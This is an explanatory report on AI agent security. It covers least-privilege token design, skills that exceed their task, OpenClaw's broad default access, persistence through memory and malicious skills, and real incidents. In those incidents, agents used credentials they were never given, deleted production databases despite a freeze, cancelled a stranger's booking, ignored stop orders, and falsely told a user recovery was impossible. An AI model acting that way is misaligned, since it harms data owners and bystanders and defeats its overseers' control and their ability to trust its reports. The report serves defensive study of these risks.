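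This is why simply dividing tools into safe and dangerous doesn't work well here. In April 2026 Microsoft (2026) said it was adding labels to the tools in the remote version of its Azure DevOps server to mark which are read-only, which are destructive, and which deal with the outside world. Labels like these help a harness decide when to ask for approval. But a pull request or a comment destroys nothing, so a harness that stopped only for destructive tools would have allowed both leaks. The labels also only describe tools, so something else has to block harmful calls.

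Each repository added to a shared token increases the risk more when more of the repositories contain outside text. Suppose all twenty repositories contain text from contributors who have access to that repository alone. With one token for everything, a contributor to any repository could steer the agent into any of the other nineteen, which makes 20 × 19 = 380 routes from one project's contributors to another project's contents. With a separate token for each repository and a fresh session each time, there are no such routes. At forty repositories, the single token would create 1,560 routes, so doubling the number of projects roughly quadruples the number of routes.

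Developers don't make twenty tokens, because doing so is tedious and they often don't know beforehand which repositories a task will involve. Invariant Labs concedes that token permissions offer some protection, but calls them rigid. It instead proposes a rule, enforced while the agent runs, that limits the agent to one repository per session. Once the agent has opened the public repository, the software refuses any call that names a different one.

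Invariant Labs sells the product that applies this rule, but the rule is sound. Ordinary code enforces it by comparing two names, so it works even if the model is completely fooled. It would have stopped the GitHub leak, and the same rule applied to projects would have stopped the Azure DevOps one. However, it prevents an agent from updating a library and a program that uses it in a different repository in the same session. It also doesn't protect the one repository the agent is allowed to use.

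Invariant Labs also argues that GitHub alone cannot fix the problem by patching its server, which seems a little too strong. Enforcing the one-repository rule requires only the repository names in successive calls, which all pass through GitHub's server, so GitHub could offer the rule as a setting. But GitHub cannot know which repositories a task needs or control what the agent does with other companies' tools.

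### Dropping to the author's privileges

The rule that David C cites from Willison and Bista would reduce the agent's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading.

The rule would limit the agent in both cases even if nobody spotted the attack. It works well in the GitHub case, where a stranger can read the public repository, comment, file issues and propose changes. After reading the stranger's issue, the agent can do only those things. It could still open the pull request that the attacker wanted, but it would have nothing private to put in it. In the Azure DevOps case, the agent would have only the access of someone who can open one project, so it couldn't reach the other project's pipeline or wiki.

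The rule also permits much of the work a maintainer wants from an agent that reads strangers' bug reports, because a stranger could do that work too. For example, the agent can reproduce the bug and propose a fix for a person to review.

But it would forbid a good deal as well:

- A customer reports on the public tracker that an app crashes at login, and the cause is in the company's private server code. The agent can't look there.
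- A fix needs testing against a service that requires a secret credential. The agent can't run the test.
- A reviewer wants to know whether a proposed change fits a design document in another project. The agent can't open the document, although the reviewer has access to both projects for exactly this sort of reason.
- A maintainer wants incoming issues labelled and sorted. Strangers can't usually do that, so the agent can't either, even though a wrong label takes seconds to correct.

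The last of these is a fault in the rule rather than an acceptable loss, because the rule is based on who may perform an action and not on how bad the action could be. A maintainer could sensibly exempt labels. The other three are harder, because the agent would have to combine a stranger's text with something the stranger must not see. For those, a person could approve the specific document or test, preferably with the agent unable to post publicly afterwards.

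If the rule is applied strictly, the order in which the agent reads things matters. Suppose it opens a private file and then the stranger's issue. Its privileges drop when it reads the issue, but the file is still in its context. Strangers can post comments, so the agent still can too, and its comment could contain the file. The rule therefore has to restrict what the agent can do with text it already holds, as well as what it can fetch next. In practice, the harness would start a fresh session before opening the issue or remove the agent's ability to post.

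The rule depends on who wrote the text, so it is easier to apply to issues and pull requests, which have named authors, than to most documents. A discussion can have a dozen authors, however, and the natural extension is to keep only the permissions that the user and all the authors share. If one commenter can open projects A and B, and another can open B and C, an agent that has read both comments keeps access only to B.

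The code itself is a bigger problem, because a long-lived repository contains text by hundreds of people, some of whom left years ago, and often copies of outside libraries. On a strict reading, the agent would lose nearly all its access on opening the first few files. A workable version would treat merged code as the maintainers' own text, since they approved it. That relies on their approval more than they may realise, because maintainers normally check whether a change works and may never consider whether a comment inside it could steer an agent. Pasted text causes a similar problem, because if a maintainer copies a customer's error report into an issue, the service records the maintainer as the author.

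So the rule is probably best as a default for agents that read outsiders' issues and pull requests, with exceptions that somebody has to grant. To enforce the rule, the harness would have to exchange the agent's token for a narrower one partway through the task, because a token typically keeps the same scope for its whole life.

### Skills that exceed the task

All these limits depend on somebody knowing what a task needs. In *SkillScope*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often agent software exceeds those needs. They studied skills, which are packages of instructions, often with scripts, that users install to teach an agent a job. They collected 110,046 skills from public marketplaces and had 68,312 left after removing duplicates and unavailable packages.

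One skill in their collection was supposed to track and chart periods of concentrated work on the user's own computer. A user who asked for a chart of the last seven days would reasonably expect the agent to read some local records. But the skill also told the agent to send the report to an outside Telegram account, and to collect and send network settings and the user's command history.

Wu and colleagues count an action as excessive if the user's request did not authorise it, or if the agent could complete the request without it. The same action can therefore be fine for one request and excessive for another. Sending a report to Telegram, for example, is fine if the user asked for it.

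The system maps the actions in a skill's instructions and scripts and picks out suspicious ones. It then writes requests that should trigger each suspicious action and runs the skill twice, once unchanged and once without the action. A language model compares the runs and judges whether the second run still did what the user asked. It also checks whether the request authorised the action.

The system flagged 6,590 skills, or 9.6% of the sample, for excessive actions. Wu and colleagues checked 300 of these by hand and estimated that 94% of all the flagged skills, or about 6,200, were real cases. A separate test on 200 hand-labelled skills suggests a lower share. The system caught 95 of the 100 bad skills in that test but wrongly flagged 6 of the 100 good ones. Because most skills in the full sample are clean, a 6% false alarm rate there would produce about 3,700 false alarms, more than half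 of all the flags. The check of 300 flagged skills is the better guide because it directly examined what the system flagged in the full sample.

Of the 16,743 requests that the system generated, 7,033 (42%) triggered excessive actions. The system generated requests only for paths that led to an action it had already flagged as possibly excessive, so the figure does not measure how often ordinary users run into the problem. Wu and colleagues nonetheless take it as a sign that the problem arises frequently under realistic requests.

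The excess came mostly from instructions written in plain language, which were responsible in 5,541 of the skills. Scripts were responsible in 1,498, and 449 skills were in both groups. A company that scanned only the scripts would miss about three quarters of the problem skills. Some of the excess was probably malicious and some just careless, such as an instruction to gather plenty of context before starting. Wu and colleagues deliberately count both.

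These figures cover what skills do and give little indication of how much access agents hold but never use. A skill that runs with a token for twenty repositories but touches only the right one counts as clean. The share of agents with more access than they need is probably far higher than 9.6%, although SkillScope can't confirm that. Unused access is still a risk when outsiders can steer the agent. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) ran four automated attack services against ten open-source agent applications. Together, the services caused verified breaches of security policy in 18 of 46 scenarios.

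Wu and colleagues also tried to repair the skills, and the results show why fixed permissions frustrate people. When they removed the excessive actions, only 144 of 249 legitimate tasks still worked. The other 105 needed an action that was excessive for a different request. When they instead allowed each action only if the user asked for it, all 249 tasks worked, and excessive actions in their tests fell from 472 to 54.

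Most of the remaining 54 came from agents overlooking the condition in a long set of instructions, or from scripts that the system had not separated cleanly. The condition is a sentence in the skill's instructions, and the model decides whether the current request satisfies it. That may be good enough when the skill is carelessly written and the model tries to follow its instructions. But if an agent has read an attacker's pull request, the attacker's text can also influence that decision, though it cannot give the agent's token access to another repository.

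## OpenClaw: a personal agent with its owner's full access

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that spread very quickly in early 2026. It usually runs on its owner's computer and can use nearly everything the owner can use there, whereas a repository token, however broad, gives an agent access to one service.

Peter Steinberger started OpenClaw on a Mac in Vienna as a weekend project called WhatsApp Relay. It was first released as Clawdbot on 24 November 2025, according to the encyclopedia article *OpenClaw*. In the post introducing the name OpenClaw, Steinberger recounts that Anthropic's lawyers asked for a name less like Claude. So the project became Moltbot on 27 January 2026 and OpenClaw within days. Willison (2026) reported in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* that it had more than 114,000 stars (public bookmarks) on GitHub by 30 January. He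 picked OpenClaw as the project most likely to end in a "Challenger disaster", because of prompt injection.

The owner talks to OpenClaw through a chat app such as WhatsApp, Telegram or Slack. A program called the gateway runs on a laptop, a home server or a rented server. It receives the messages, holds the logins, passes text to a language model and runs the tools the model picks. The agent can execute any command on the machine, read and write files, browse the web and send messages. It can also schedule jobs to run when nobody is talking to it. MITRE (2026), a US non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, investigated OpenClaw in February and singled out its ability to act across a user's systems without continuous human oversight.

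### The owner's identity by default

On a typical home installation, the gateway runs under the owner's user account, so the operating system treats the agent's commands as the owner's. The agent also uses chat accounts the owner has connected. Since August, setup has also looked for ChatGPT or Claude subscriptions and access keys already on the computer, according to Rudolph's *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally* (2026). Outside services usually can't distinguish the agent's requests from the owner's.

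OpenClaw runs commands without asking for approval unless the owner changes a setting. Its *Security trust model* calls this "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself". OpenClaw can run commands in a sandbox, but the owner has to turn that on.

The maintainers put more effort into controlling who may talk to the agent. By default, a stranger who messages it gets a pairing code, and the agent ignores the message until the owner approves the sender. The gateway also listens only for connections from its own machine, and OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* explains that it refuses outside connections without working authentication. An owner who weakens that authentication and opens the gateway to the internet could give strangers direct control of the agent, with no injection needed.

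These are good defaults, but they cover only who can message the agent, not what it reads while doing its job. The maintainers warn in the OpenClaw documentation that injection can happen even if only the owner can message the agent.

Rudolph, the OpenClaw Foundation's community manager, suggests a simple first use: the agent watches a parent's inbox for emails from school and sends a Telegram message when homework is due. Anyone who knows the parent's email address can now write text that the agent may read. If one such email misled the agent on a default installation, it could reach a great deal that has nothing to do with school:

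| Within reach | What a misled agent could do with it |
|---|---|
| Files the owner's account can open | Read, change or delete them |
| The command line | Run or install programs |
| Stored logins, and websites open in a browser the agent controls | Act as the owner there, or copy the credentials for someone else to use |
| Chat accounts | Write to the owner's contacts as the owner |
| Transcripts of earlier conversations | Disclose whatever the owner once told the agent |
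| Other computers the owner has paired with the gateway | Run commands on those too |
| Schedules and saved instructions | Keep acting after the conversation ends |

In OpenAI's terms, the maximum completed effect is close to anything the owner could do at the keyboard. A bank's requirement to confirm each payment on a separate phone would still stop a transfer, but OpenClaw does not provide that control.

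When several people share one gateway, an agent running outside a sandbox can by default read every other agent's conversations there, including other users' transcripts. The maintainers support sharing a gateway only among people who trust each other, but any of those people can still ask the agent to summarise an untrustworthy document.

### Memory as a lasting source of influence

OpenClaw keeps transcripts, notes and standing instructions on disk so it can use them in later conversations. Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (19 February 2026) warns that an attacker who gets content into these files can steer the agent long after it read the message that carried it.

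Suppose a misleading email causes the agent to note that an outside address belongs to the family's accountant. Nothing leaves the computer that day, and the note remains even if the owner deletes the email. A month later, the owner asks the agent to send the tax papers to the accountant, and the agent uses the address in its notes. A check on whether the action matches the request would probably pass it, because the owner did ask for the papers to be sent.

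The EchoLeak attacker had to take whatever was in Copilot's input at the time, but a saved note can wait for a better moment.

Memory also undermines defences that depend on a new session starting clean, such as Meta's Rule of Two and Invariant Labs' one-repository rule. If the agent loads notes that it wrote while reading a stranger's text, it brings some of the stranger's influence into the new session. The rule of dropping to the author's privileges is also hard to apply, because the agent is the author of its own notes. The harness would have to record which outside text was in the agent's context when it wrote each note.

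Harmful changes can also persist outside the agent's memory. Microsoft lists scheduled jobs, altered tasks, permanently approved tools, and new OAuth consents, which are permissions a user grants an app to use an online account. These are all ordinary settings, so antivirus software, which looks for malicious programs, may not flag something like a job scheduled to run every night.

Some owners also connected their agents to Moltbook, a site where agents post and read each other's posts, often on a schedule. Microsoft points out that one malicious post there can reach many agents. An agent that saves the post's instructions could later act on them during private work unrelated to Moltbook.

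### Skills from a public registry

Users extend OpenClaw with skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts. Wu and colleagues found that skills often go beyond their task. Most come from ClawHub, a public registry. Microsoft compares installing a skill to installing privileged code, since its scripts run with whatever access the agent has. In permissive setups, the agent may install a skill by itself because it looks useful for the current job.

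Microsoft describes how an attack through a malicious skill would typically proceed. An attacker publishes the skill and promotes it in the community, or waits for people to find it through search. Once installed, the skill targets the agent's stored tokens and standing instructions. With a valid token, the attacker can use online services through their normal interfaces, where the activity resembles automation that the owner set up. The skill then changes a schedule or a setting so that the attacker keeps control.

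This chain is hypothetical, but malicious skills do exist. Microsoft refers to public reports of them in registries, without giving a total, and adds that some were malware with little attempt at disguise.

The maintainers' own figures show how hard the ClawHub registry is to police. *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, Steinberger's spring 2026 post on the OpenClaw blog, reports that the team closed more than 700 ClawHub moderation issues in one month. About 460 of them, nearly two thirds, were appeals from authors whose skills the automatic scanner had wrongly marked as suspicious. The figures don't show how many harmful skills got through.

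OpenClaw also scans plugins, which run inside the gateway, and blocks installation if it finds dangerous code. But a code scan misses harmful instructions written in plain English.

A skill can also change after the owner has reviewed it. OpenClaw watches its skill folders and can load an edited instruction file on the agent's next turn. The maintainers therefore advise owners to treat those folders as trusted code and restrict who can write to them. On a default installation the agent itself can write to them, so fully restricting write access requires a sandbox or a separate user account.

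### Running it on a separate machine with separate accounts

Microsoft's view in February was that OpenClaw is unsuitable for an ordinary work or personal computer, and that most organisations might do best not to run it at all. For those that want to try it anyway, Microsoft set out a minimum. The measures limit different things:

| Measure | What it limits | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A separate computer or virtual machine, not used for daily work | The owner's files and open browser sessions are out of reach | Any account the owner signs into on the new machine |
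| Accounts and tokens created only for the agent, with few permissions | The agent can't act as the owner, and someone can revoke its access without locking the owner out | Whatever people share with those accounts |
| Non-sensitive data only | A leak costs little | Harmful actions, such as messages sent from the agent's account |
| Outgoing connections only to known destinations | Stolen data has fewer ways out | Leaks through a permitted service, as in the GitHub demonstration |
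| Regular review of saved instructions and settings | How long a planted instruction survives | Harm done before the review |
| Regular reinstallation, and an immediate one if the agent behaves oddly | Changes that nobody noticed | Tokens that someone has already copied |

A separate computer protects much less without separate accounts. Someone who buys a small desktop for the agent but signs it into their own email, chat and cloud storage has protected the files on their laptop and not much else. Separate accounts on the owner's usual laptop also give incomplete protection, because the agent can run commands there and the owner's saved logins are on the same disk. For someone who can manage only one of the two, separate accounts are probably better, since most people keep the things they would hate to lose in online services.

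Microsoft notes that a backup of the agent's working folder leaves out its credentials, while a backup of the whole OpenClaw folder includes them. The full backup is easier to restore but is also worth stealing. Restoring either one can bring back a planted instruction if the agent saved it before the backup was made. Any token an outsider already holds will still work after a clean installation, so the owner also has to revoke the old tokens.

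The basic measures Microsoft recommends don't require the security products it sells, though much of its post explains how to use those products. Others with different interests recommend much the same measures. Sophos' *The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot for enterprise AI security* calls OpenClaw a research project that people can run safely only in a disposable sandbox without sensitive data. Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, points to OpenClaw's limited built-in controls and tells users to add guardrails and apply least privilege themselves. OpenClaw's own maintainers advise companies to give a shared agent a dedicated machine, user account and browser profile, and to keep it out of personal Apple and Google accounts and password managers.

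### Why owners grant the access anyway

Following this advice removes much of what people install OpenClaw for. In Rudolph's second example, the owner's brother sends a message asking which iPad the owner bought for their father. The owner tells the agent to find out and reply, so it reads the message, searches the owner's email for the receipt and answers. The agent could not do this on Microsoft's isolated machine, with new accounts and nothing sensitive, because it would have neither the message nor the receipt.

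This small favour also needs all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta: private mail, text that other people wrote, and a way to send something out. No choice of permissions avoids this, because the task is to take something from a private mailbox and send it to another person.

For the school reminders, by contrast, the parent could set a mail rule that forwards only the school's messages to a separate mailbox, and give the agent access to that mailbox and a way to message the parent. With no command line and no web access, the worst it could do is send a wrong reminder or miss a real one. A fair amount of what people want from a personal assistant is probably similar, and the broad default access exposes them to far more risk than these jobs require.

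For the iPad question, the agent could ask for approval before it messages anyone except the owner. The owner would see the recipient and the text, and approving would take one tap. This would protect the mailbox only if the command line and the browser were also off, since the agent could use either to send data out unseen.

If OpenClaw asked for approval more often, people would go back to approving requests without reading them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 agent systems as of April 2026 and found that 15 ask users to approve actions while the agent works. It notes that a single coding task can produce dozens of prompts, and describes open defaults as frictionless but prone to incidents and closed ones as safe but obstructive. OpenClaw's default is at the open end. That suits an assistant that people text while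 they are out, because a job that stops for approval may wait for hours.

Steinberger's launch slogan was "Your assistant. Your machine. Your rules." The slogan rests on a reasonable argument that adults may take risks with their own computers, but those computers also hold other people's information. The brother never agreed to have an agent read his messages, and an employer may not know that a work account is signed in on the same laptop.

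### What the maintainers changed in 2026

Security researchers sent the project 1,309 reports between 10 January and 30 April, about twelve a day, by Steinberger's count. The maintainers published 535 as security advisories and closed 746 as invalid. They rejected 95 of the 109 reports marked critical, many because they described only that the agent runs commands, which it is designed to do. Still, 535 published advisories in sixteen weeks is a lot for software that holds people's logins. Steinberger says the real bugs included authentication failures, sandbox escapes and mistakes in handling approvals.

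These counts leave out most of the problem described above, because the maintainers close reports of prompt injection unless the injection also gets past a login, a policy or a sandbox. This is a reasonable way to sort bugs, since no patch will stop a model from being misled. But it means the school email could cause all the harm in the first table without exploiting anything the maintainers count as a vulnerability in OpenClaw.

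The maintainers' design does assume that the model can be misled, and some of their fixes reflect this. Version 2026.4.23 restricted which of OpenClaw's settings the agent may change. Earlier versions blocked a list of dangerous changes. The code now permits a short list of harmless changes and refuses all others, which protects settings that nobody thought about. The restriction was added because the model "is not a trusted principal", according to the advisory in the vulnerability database OSV (2026). It covers changes that the agent makes through the gateway. The maintainers treat anyone who can edit OpenClaw's own files as a trusted operator, so the restriction is most useful when the agent's command line is sandboxed or turned off.

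Steinberger also disputes *Agents of Chaos*, a February paper in which twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and found serious failures. The researchers had given the agents administrator rights, disabled guardrails, allowed broad command-line access and used no sandbox. Steinberger objects that this is not the default setup. His objection is fair for the administrator rights and disabled guardrails. It is weaker for the command-line access and lack of a sandbox because, according to the project's own documentation, commands run without approval prompts by default and the sandbox is optional.

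Version 2.0 followed on 30 August, with contributions from 933 people. It simplified installation and let several people work with one agent. It also added a protected store for passwords and keys and a new sandbox for untrusted code. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a digest of a report in The Register, notes that the store does not encrypt these secrets on disk and that the new sandbox is off by default.

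The security firm Trail of Bits also audited the code. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) lists 24 confirmed flaws, two of them high severity and none critical, and reports that the maintainers fixed everything that needed action. Some flaws let permissions get lost as a request passed through several steps, and others let OpenClaw check one resource and then act on another. Fixing such bugs is important for owners who have set limits, because it makes those limits hold, but it does little for owners who have set none.

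Two tests by Parvez Mohammed suggest that many owners are still in that position. In the first, in September, a new installation showed the setting "Default (Full Access)" and ran commands without approval, according to ClawBeat's summary, *I Gave OpenClaw Access to My Mac* (2026). In the second, covered in ClawBeat's *I Tested OpenClaw’s Security Boundaries* (2026), an agent using a small local model read, changed and deleted files outside its assigned folder. It refused one request to create a file there, but the refusal presumably came from the model rather than from an access restriction, since nothing had blocked the other actions. OpenClaw's built-in security check did flag the missing sandbox as critical.

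Steinberger now leads a team at OpenAI, which supports OpenClaw and runs persistent agents like it. *Securing persistent agents like OpenClaw at OpenAI* describes giving these agents a sandbox, their own identities, monitoring and automatic review of their actions. Someone installing OpenClaw at home can get some of these protections by turning on the sandbox and creating separate accounts, but the default setup does neither.

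## Deleted databases and altered bookings: damage without an attacker

An agent can cause the same kinds of damage even when nobody is trying to mislead it. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the business software community SaaStr, was building an app on Replit, whose AI agent writes and runs code. He had told the agent to change nothing, but it deleted the app's live database.

### The Replit freeze

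Lemkin had told the agent about the freeze repeatedly. Fortune (2025) describes a "code and action freeze" meant to protect live systems, and SFist (2025) mentions a standing order to show every proposed change before making it. According to SaaStr's own account, he gave eleven warnings in capital letters.

The agent could delete the data because the app used one database for both testing and real customers' data. Developers normally keep these in separate development and production databases, but Replit did not separate them at the time, and SaaStr admits that this had not occurred to anyone there. When some queries came back empty, the agent ran destructive commands that deleted 1,206 records of executives and about 1,196 company profiles.

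The agent then falsely told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. The Stack pointed out that Replit's introductory documentation described a rollback that covered database changes. Neon, which supplied Replit's databases, had also publicised the checkpoints of code and data that the rollback relied on. SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on recovery. The software engineer Vanlightly recounts that Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and recovered the data. A user who believed the agent might have given up on data that was still there.

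Within days Replit announced separate development and production databases, which Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes as a beta release. Replit also gave the agent its recovery documentation and announced a mode in which the agent plans without changing anything.

### The PocketOS token

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent was working on a routine task for PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was in the staging environment, a separate copy of the company's system for testing, when it ran into mismatched credentials. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the company's founder, Crane, recounts that the agent tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the firm that hosts PocketOS's systems. It looked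 for a token, found one in an unrelated file and used it to delete the volume, which held the production database. The deletion took nine seconds.

PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom web domains. Crane did not know that it could also delete storage. Railway agrees that the token carried far more authority than its purpose required. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the token had access to the whole account, the broadest scope Railway offers.

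Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether PocketOS could have chosen a narrower token. Crane says every Railway token is effectively all-powerful. Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to one workspace, or to one project and environment, but concedes that Railway's setup steps made the broad token the easiest to create. Both seem partly right. Railway's narrower tokens limit where a token works, while Crane also wanted to limit what it can do. A token for managing live web domains would probably have needed access to the production environment, and Abdelwahab doesn't say that such a token could be barred from deleting volumes there.

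Nobody had given this token to the agent, either. It would not have been on a list of the credentials PocketOS meant its agent to have, but the agent could use any working credential in any file it could open. In *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a Railway forum thread started by sungkhum, one reply says that customers should be fine if they don't leave a production key in a random file. That's good advice, but people decide where to store a key based on what they think it can access.

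The backups seemed to be gone too. Crane found that Railway kept a volume's backups in the volume itself, and the latest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, drivers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payments, calendars and confirmation emails. More than thirty hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover anything.

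Abdelwahab and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* both report that PocketOS got all its data back. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface, and Railway keeps separate off-site copies in case of disaster. The post doesn't say which copy the recovery used. PocketOS had better backups than it knew, but it couldn't restore them itself, so they didn't help the rental firms that Saturday.

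### The gym waiting list

A gym member in Australia lost much less than either company, but apparently never recovered the loss. In *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical*, Bird describes setting up an OpenClaw agent, again running Claude Opus 4.6, to book popular classes. The agent found that the gym's booking system would let it reserve classes months too early and cancel other members' reservations. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642* dates the episode to April 2026, but it became widely known only when the Australian broadcaster ABC reported it on 10 August.

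Bird was fourth on a waiting list. According to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*, the agent reported cancelling the first person's place as a test, which moved Bird up to third. Bird told it to undo this, but it couldn't, because the booking system checked whose account was involved when someone made a booking or joined a list. The system made no such check for cancellations, which is why the agent could remove a stranger. That person could rejoin only at the end of the list.

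The evidence for this case is thinner. Bird's essay says that the agent could cancel other people's places, but not that it did. The claim that it removed someone comes from the ABC's report. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) says the agent acted after Bird asked to move up the list, while The Next Web says the cancellation came first. Information Age notes that many readers doubted the story because Bird works for a company that sells AI products. But the flaw is ordinary, and the account is plausible. In either order, asking to move up a list is not permission to cancel a stranger's place, though it may lead an agent to take a shortcut if the gym offers no proper way to move up.

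Bird could not have prevented this by choosing a narrower login. An ordinary member's account was presumably the least access the agent needed to book a class, and the gym's mistake gave every such account power over everyone else's bookings.

### Why a written freeze is not a limit

| | Instruction | Technical permission | Effect | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Change nothing | Write access to the app's only database | Live records deleted | The user could roll back, despite what the agent said |
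| PocketOS | Do a routine task in staging | A token for the whole hosting account | Production volume deleted | Only the hosting company could recover the latest data |
| Gym | Book classes, and perhaps move up a list | A login that could cancel anyone's place | A stranger lost first place | The agent could not undo it |

In all three cases, the agent's permissions allowed the damage, regardless of its instructions. A software company can enforce a code freeze by switching off the system that publishes changes, so that even a careless developer can't publish one. Lemkin's freeze was text in the agent's input. It could influence which command the model chose, but the harness ran that command with the same database access as before.

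Instructions still make a forbidden action less likely, but an agent takes many actions in the hundred-odd hours that Lemkin spent on the app. If it had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking the freeze at each step, the odds of it doing so within 700 steps would be about even. Repeating the instruction eleven times may lower that chance, but the agent still has the access it needs to break the freeze.

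Written rules also have gaps. Crane asked the PocketOS agent why it had deleted the volume, and it replied with a list of rules it had broken. The reply is weak evidence about the cause, because a model asked to explain itself will write something plausible whether or not it is true. But the reply quotes one of the rules, which banned destructive commands in git, the program developers use to track changes to code. The rule's literal wording didn't cover deleting storage at a hosting company. Crane concludes that such rules are "advisory, not enforcing", and that the limits belong in the token system and in the services that carry out the deletion.

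An order to stop can fail in the same way. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a safety director at Meta, told an OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting, but it began mass-deleting Yue's inbox. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that Yue could not stop it by sending messages from a phone and had to run to the computer it was on.

OpenClaw's creator, Steinberger, told Information Age that the latest models from the top labs will usually reject the kind of behaviour seen in the gym case. That may well be true, but a stranger's place on the list shouldn't depend on what a model usually does. The Next Web also cites a TechRadar writer who now ends every prompt by telling the agent to use only the options open to an ordinary user and to ask before doing anything irreversible. This instruction is easy to add and probably helps, but it is the same kind of safeguard that failed Lemkin and Yue.

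### Separating test and production

The agent could not have deleted Lemkin's data without write access to it. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database, and it reads live data from a read-only copy. This prevents the agent from deleting customers' records, but it can still read them and could disclose them.

The agent can still affect live data indirectly. It can change the structure of the development database, and Replit applies those changes to production when the user publishes the app. If the agent has removed a column, publishing deletes the customers' data in that column. Replit therefore flags changes that could lose data, lets the user try them on a copy of production, and applies them only after the user approves. This takes longer than editing one shared database, and publishing can briefly take the app offline.

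Some users dislike the slower process. In the forum thread *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, one user accepts the reasons for separate databases but finds them "a little annoying" while an app is changing quickly. Another suggests connecting the live app to the development database, which would bring back the earlier speed but also the earlier risk. In *Support for moving and updating databases between dev and production*, a user who first worked with databases in 1989 wanted to turn a free-text field into a fixed list of values without losing live data, but could see no way to do it while production databases were still in beta.

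PocketOS had already separated its environments, but the separation failed because a production credential was in a file the agent could read. Two environments are separate for an agent only if nothing it can open in one gives it access to the other.

### Delayed deletion and backups

Before the PocketOS incident, a customer who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. The same deletion through Railway's API, the interface that programs use, took effect at once. Railway has since extended the 48-hour window to the API. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion, so with that window in place, PocketOS could have undone it with little disruption instead of losing a weekend.

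A 48-hour window can be too short, because a small company may not notice a Friday afternoon deletion until Monday. Replit allows seven days to recover a removed production database. A longer window means paying to store unwanted data for longer and waiting longer before sensitive data is really gone. But delayed deletion slows the agent less than the other controls do, because the agent doesn't have to wait for anyone.

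It protects only against deletion, though. An agent can also overwrite good records with bad ones, and SFist reports that Lemkin accused Replit's agent of fabricating user data. Replit lets its customers undo damage like that by restoring a production database to a chosen moment. But people keep using a live app, so restoring its database to noon to remove a mistake the agent made at 12:05 also removes every genuine order placed after noon. Those orders are lost unless someone re-enters them by hand. Rolling back a development database does much less harm because it contains no customer orders.

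Backups need to be inaccessible with any credential the agent might find. Crane objects that a copy stored in the same volume is in the "same blast radius as the original". A separate copy requires more storage and some administration, and restoring from a nightly copy can still lose up to a day's work. Somebody also has to practise restoring the backup without relying on the agent, given what Replit's agent told Lemkin about the rollback.

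### A fresh decision before irreversible acts

Crane wants services to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete alone, and suggests typing the volume's name or approving by text message or email. Typing the name would not work, because an agent can do that too. Email would fail with an agent like OpenClaw that reads its owner's inbox. Approval on a device the agent can't control is better, but jobs can stall while they wait and people may approve requests without reading them, so these requests should be rare. Delayed deletion helps, because a deletion that someone can undo for a week needs less scrutiny beforehand.

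The harder problem is knowing which acts are irreversible. The same Railway deletion could be undone if made from the dashboard but, as far as the customer could tell, not if made through the API. The gym agent apparently discovered only after making the cancellation that it couldn't undo it. Bird got to approve the email reporting the flaw to the software provider, but not the cancellation.

The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber security agency, responded to the ABC's report the next day. ASD (2026) advised people to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to have a person review and approve their actions, particularly where other users or outside services are involved. The advice about review and approval would have helped Bird more, because booking a gym class sounds low-risk.

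The gym could have prevented the cancellation by checking who owned each booking. Bird could have prevented it by giving the agent a tool that only books a named class for Bird's own account, and no other access to the gym's system. Bird wouldn't need to approve each use of such a tool. But somebody would have to build one for every site the agent uses, and people install general-purpose agents largely to avoid that work.

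## How well models resist instructions in what they read

Separate databases and purpose-built tools take effort, and many people would rather give an agent broad access and rely on the model to behave safely. If an attacker hijacks a supplier's email, the model has to ignore the instruction to send out the customer list and still finish the summary. Models do this far more reliably than they did a year ago. If a model did it every time, users wouldn't have to worry about malicious instructions in emails, though the model could still delete a database by mistake, as Replit's agent did.

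It is hard to say how close today's models are to that, because Anthropic's published figures for Claude Opus 5 alone range from 0% to 91% depending on the test.

### What an attack success rate measures

Researchers measure resistance with an attack success rate, the share of injection attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. They give an agent an ordinary task and let an attacker control some of the text it reads. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker controls the wording of a marketing email in the inbox. The attack succeeds if the assistant marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary.

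How testers set up an attack can change the result a great deal. They may use a fixed attacker, which replays injections that worked on other models, or an adaptive one, which revises its injections after seeing how models respond. They may allow one attempt at each scenario or 200. They may test the model alone or with the extra filters its developer runs in a finished product.

An attack success rate also depends on whether it counts attempts or scenarios, and a press release could correctly use either. Suppose an attacker makes 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios and succeeds exactly once in each of ten scenarios. The success rate is then 0.125% of attempts, or 25% of scenarios.

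### The public competition

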